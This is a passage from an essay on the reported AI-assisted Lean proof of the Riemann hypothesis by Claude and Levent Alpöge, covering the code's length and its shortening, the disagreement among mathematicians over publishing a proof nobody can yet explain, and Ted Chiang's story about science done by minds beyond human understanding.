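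At one line a minute for sixteen hours a day, a person would need about 50 years to read the code. Alpöge had said that a written proof would exceed 250,000 pages, but he later said this was a joke and that the code was "full of garbage". ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including many established theories that no one had written in Lean before.

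Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published a version with 76,000 lines, which is 99.6% shorter. They and Claude had expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for steps they could simplify, and condensed it again. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. Reading this version at a line a minute would take about 80 days.

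The original length was therefore a poor guide to how hard the proof had to be. A machine may stop at the first proof that works, however long it is. As Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes, once a proof is in Lean, people can shorten it and check automatically that it still works. But Claude did much of the shortening too, so the people who benefited didn't necessarily understand how Claude had done it.

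The proof's ideas look more familiar than its length might suggest. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note in which Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a human argument that Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He was particularly impressed by how long Claude suggested making one chain of mathematical transformations, but added, "what else could it be?" He hadn't thought of it himself, but he could see why it made sense.

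*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, which use tools that number theorists already know. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. As a much simpler example, the only whole number from 0 to 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 is 0. Such conflicts between divisibility and size help control the error in predicting how many primes there are.

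Understanding the main idea is still far from understanding the proof. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Rubinstein's 265-page draft leaves several intermediate results unproved. Two other groups have written versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI, but Root.cz reports that no one had independently reviewed the full argument by the end of November. Perhaps no human understands all of it yet, but that isn't strong evidence that no human could. Grigori Perelman wrote his proof of the Poincaré conjecture without AI, and experts still took about three years to check it.

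The proof is better evidence against the ceiling claim, although how much better depends on how we count the human contribution. Experts hadn't expected it so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Someone who thinks people with tools are near the ceiling could still call Claude a tool and credit Alpöge. This is fair as long as a person chooses the approach and recognises the good ideas. It would be much less convincing for a result that came from a single prompt, because by that reasoning people would get credit for anything a machine achieved.

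### Whether the explanation can wait

In the past, mathematicians usually checked a proof by following it, so they rarely had to choose between knowing that a theorem was true and knowing why. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, says that mathematicians valued proofs as a sign of human understanding, and that a proof is no longer a reliable sign when a machine can produce one that nobody understands. He proposes giving academic credit not only for a new proof but also for a "motivated explanation", which the October manuscripts still need.

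Mathematicians disagree about whether it is acceptable to publish a proof before anyone can explain it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called Alpöge's decision to do so "frankly completely outrageous", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared the proof to a volume in a library of every possible book, which Alpöge had found but did not claim to have written in the usual sense.

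Calegari is about as far from Park's position as any prominent mathematician in the debate, but the two aren't very far apart. Calegari also tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he thinks a verified proof is a good place to start looking for it. The rapid shortening of the Riemann proof supports his view, since people could test each simplification against a result they already trusted. Park's worry applies better to theorems that aren't famous enough for anyone to spend months on them, which could remain verified but unexplained for decades.

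De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people have said it solved chess and Go. Buckmaster has compared the present to Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. People still enjoy playing chess against each other because each game is a new contest, but once a machine has proved a theorem, a mathematician can no longer be the first to prove it. She can still try to understand why it is true, which she can't learn from a Lean check of the proof.

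### Chiang's story about the end of human science

Ted Chiang imagined a more extreme version of this situation in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial for a scientific journal that hasn't received any original research for 25 years. A gene therapy that alters the brain before birth has created "metahumans", who now make all the important discoveries. They share their results directly from brain to brain. Human scientists get only crude translations, and spend their time interpreting these and taking apart metahuman inventions to see how they work.

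The mathematicians reconstructing the Riemann proof are doing something similar, but they have some advantages over Chiang's scientists. The whole proof is in a language that people designed, and the mathematicians can ask an AI system to explain a step, rewrite it or try a simpler approach. Sernau's team also published a longer version of the code, about 300,000 lines, with notes for human readers. In Chiang's story, the metahumans have little interest in helping ordinary people keep up. If Chiang is right, people might be left behind because no one bothered to teach them, even if they could learn.

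The editorial ends with a reminder that ordinary humans invented the technology that created metahumans. That resembles Chollet's view that a civilisation, rather than any one mind, creates superhuman AI. It is some comfort to Chiang's scientists, but it doesn't help them make new discoveries. The story assumes that the metahumans' ideas are beyond human understanding, so it illustrates the incomprehension claim but isn't evidence for it.

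### How far these machines resemble a superior mind

The AI systems that prove theorems learned largely from books and papers that people wrote, so it isn't surprising that their proofs rely on concepts people know. A mind that developed its own mathematics from scratch might organise it very differently. AlphaZero learned without human games, but people invented chess, with rules simple enough for a child to learn.

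The problems also come from people. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone could prove it, and they had spent 167 years developing tools to attack it. We would expect a better chance of understanding the answer to such a question than to one that only a machine would generate. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly announced solutions to problems that were already famous, since those are the ones that impress people. If one of their systems had found a theorem whose statement no mathematician could understand, it would be hard to tell whether the theorem was profound or just very long and trivial.

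These successes are also in areas where it is easy to check whether a machine is right. A chess program wins or loses the game, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Medicine has no check this quick, so a doctor who couldn't understand a machine's reasons for a treatment would find it much harder to tell whether they were wrong.
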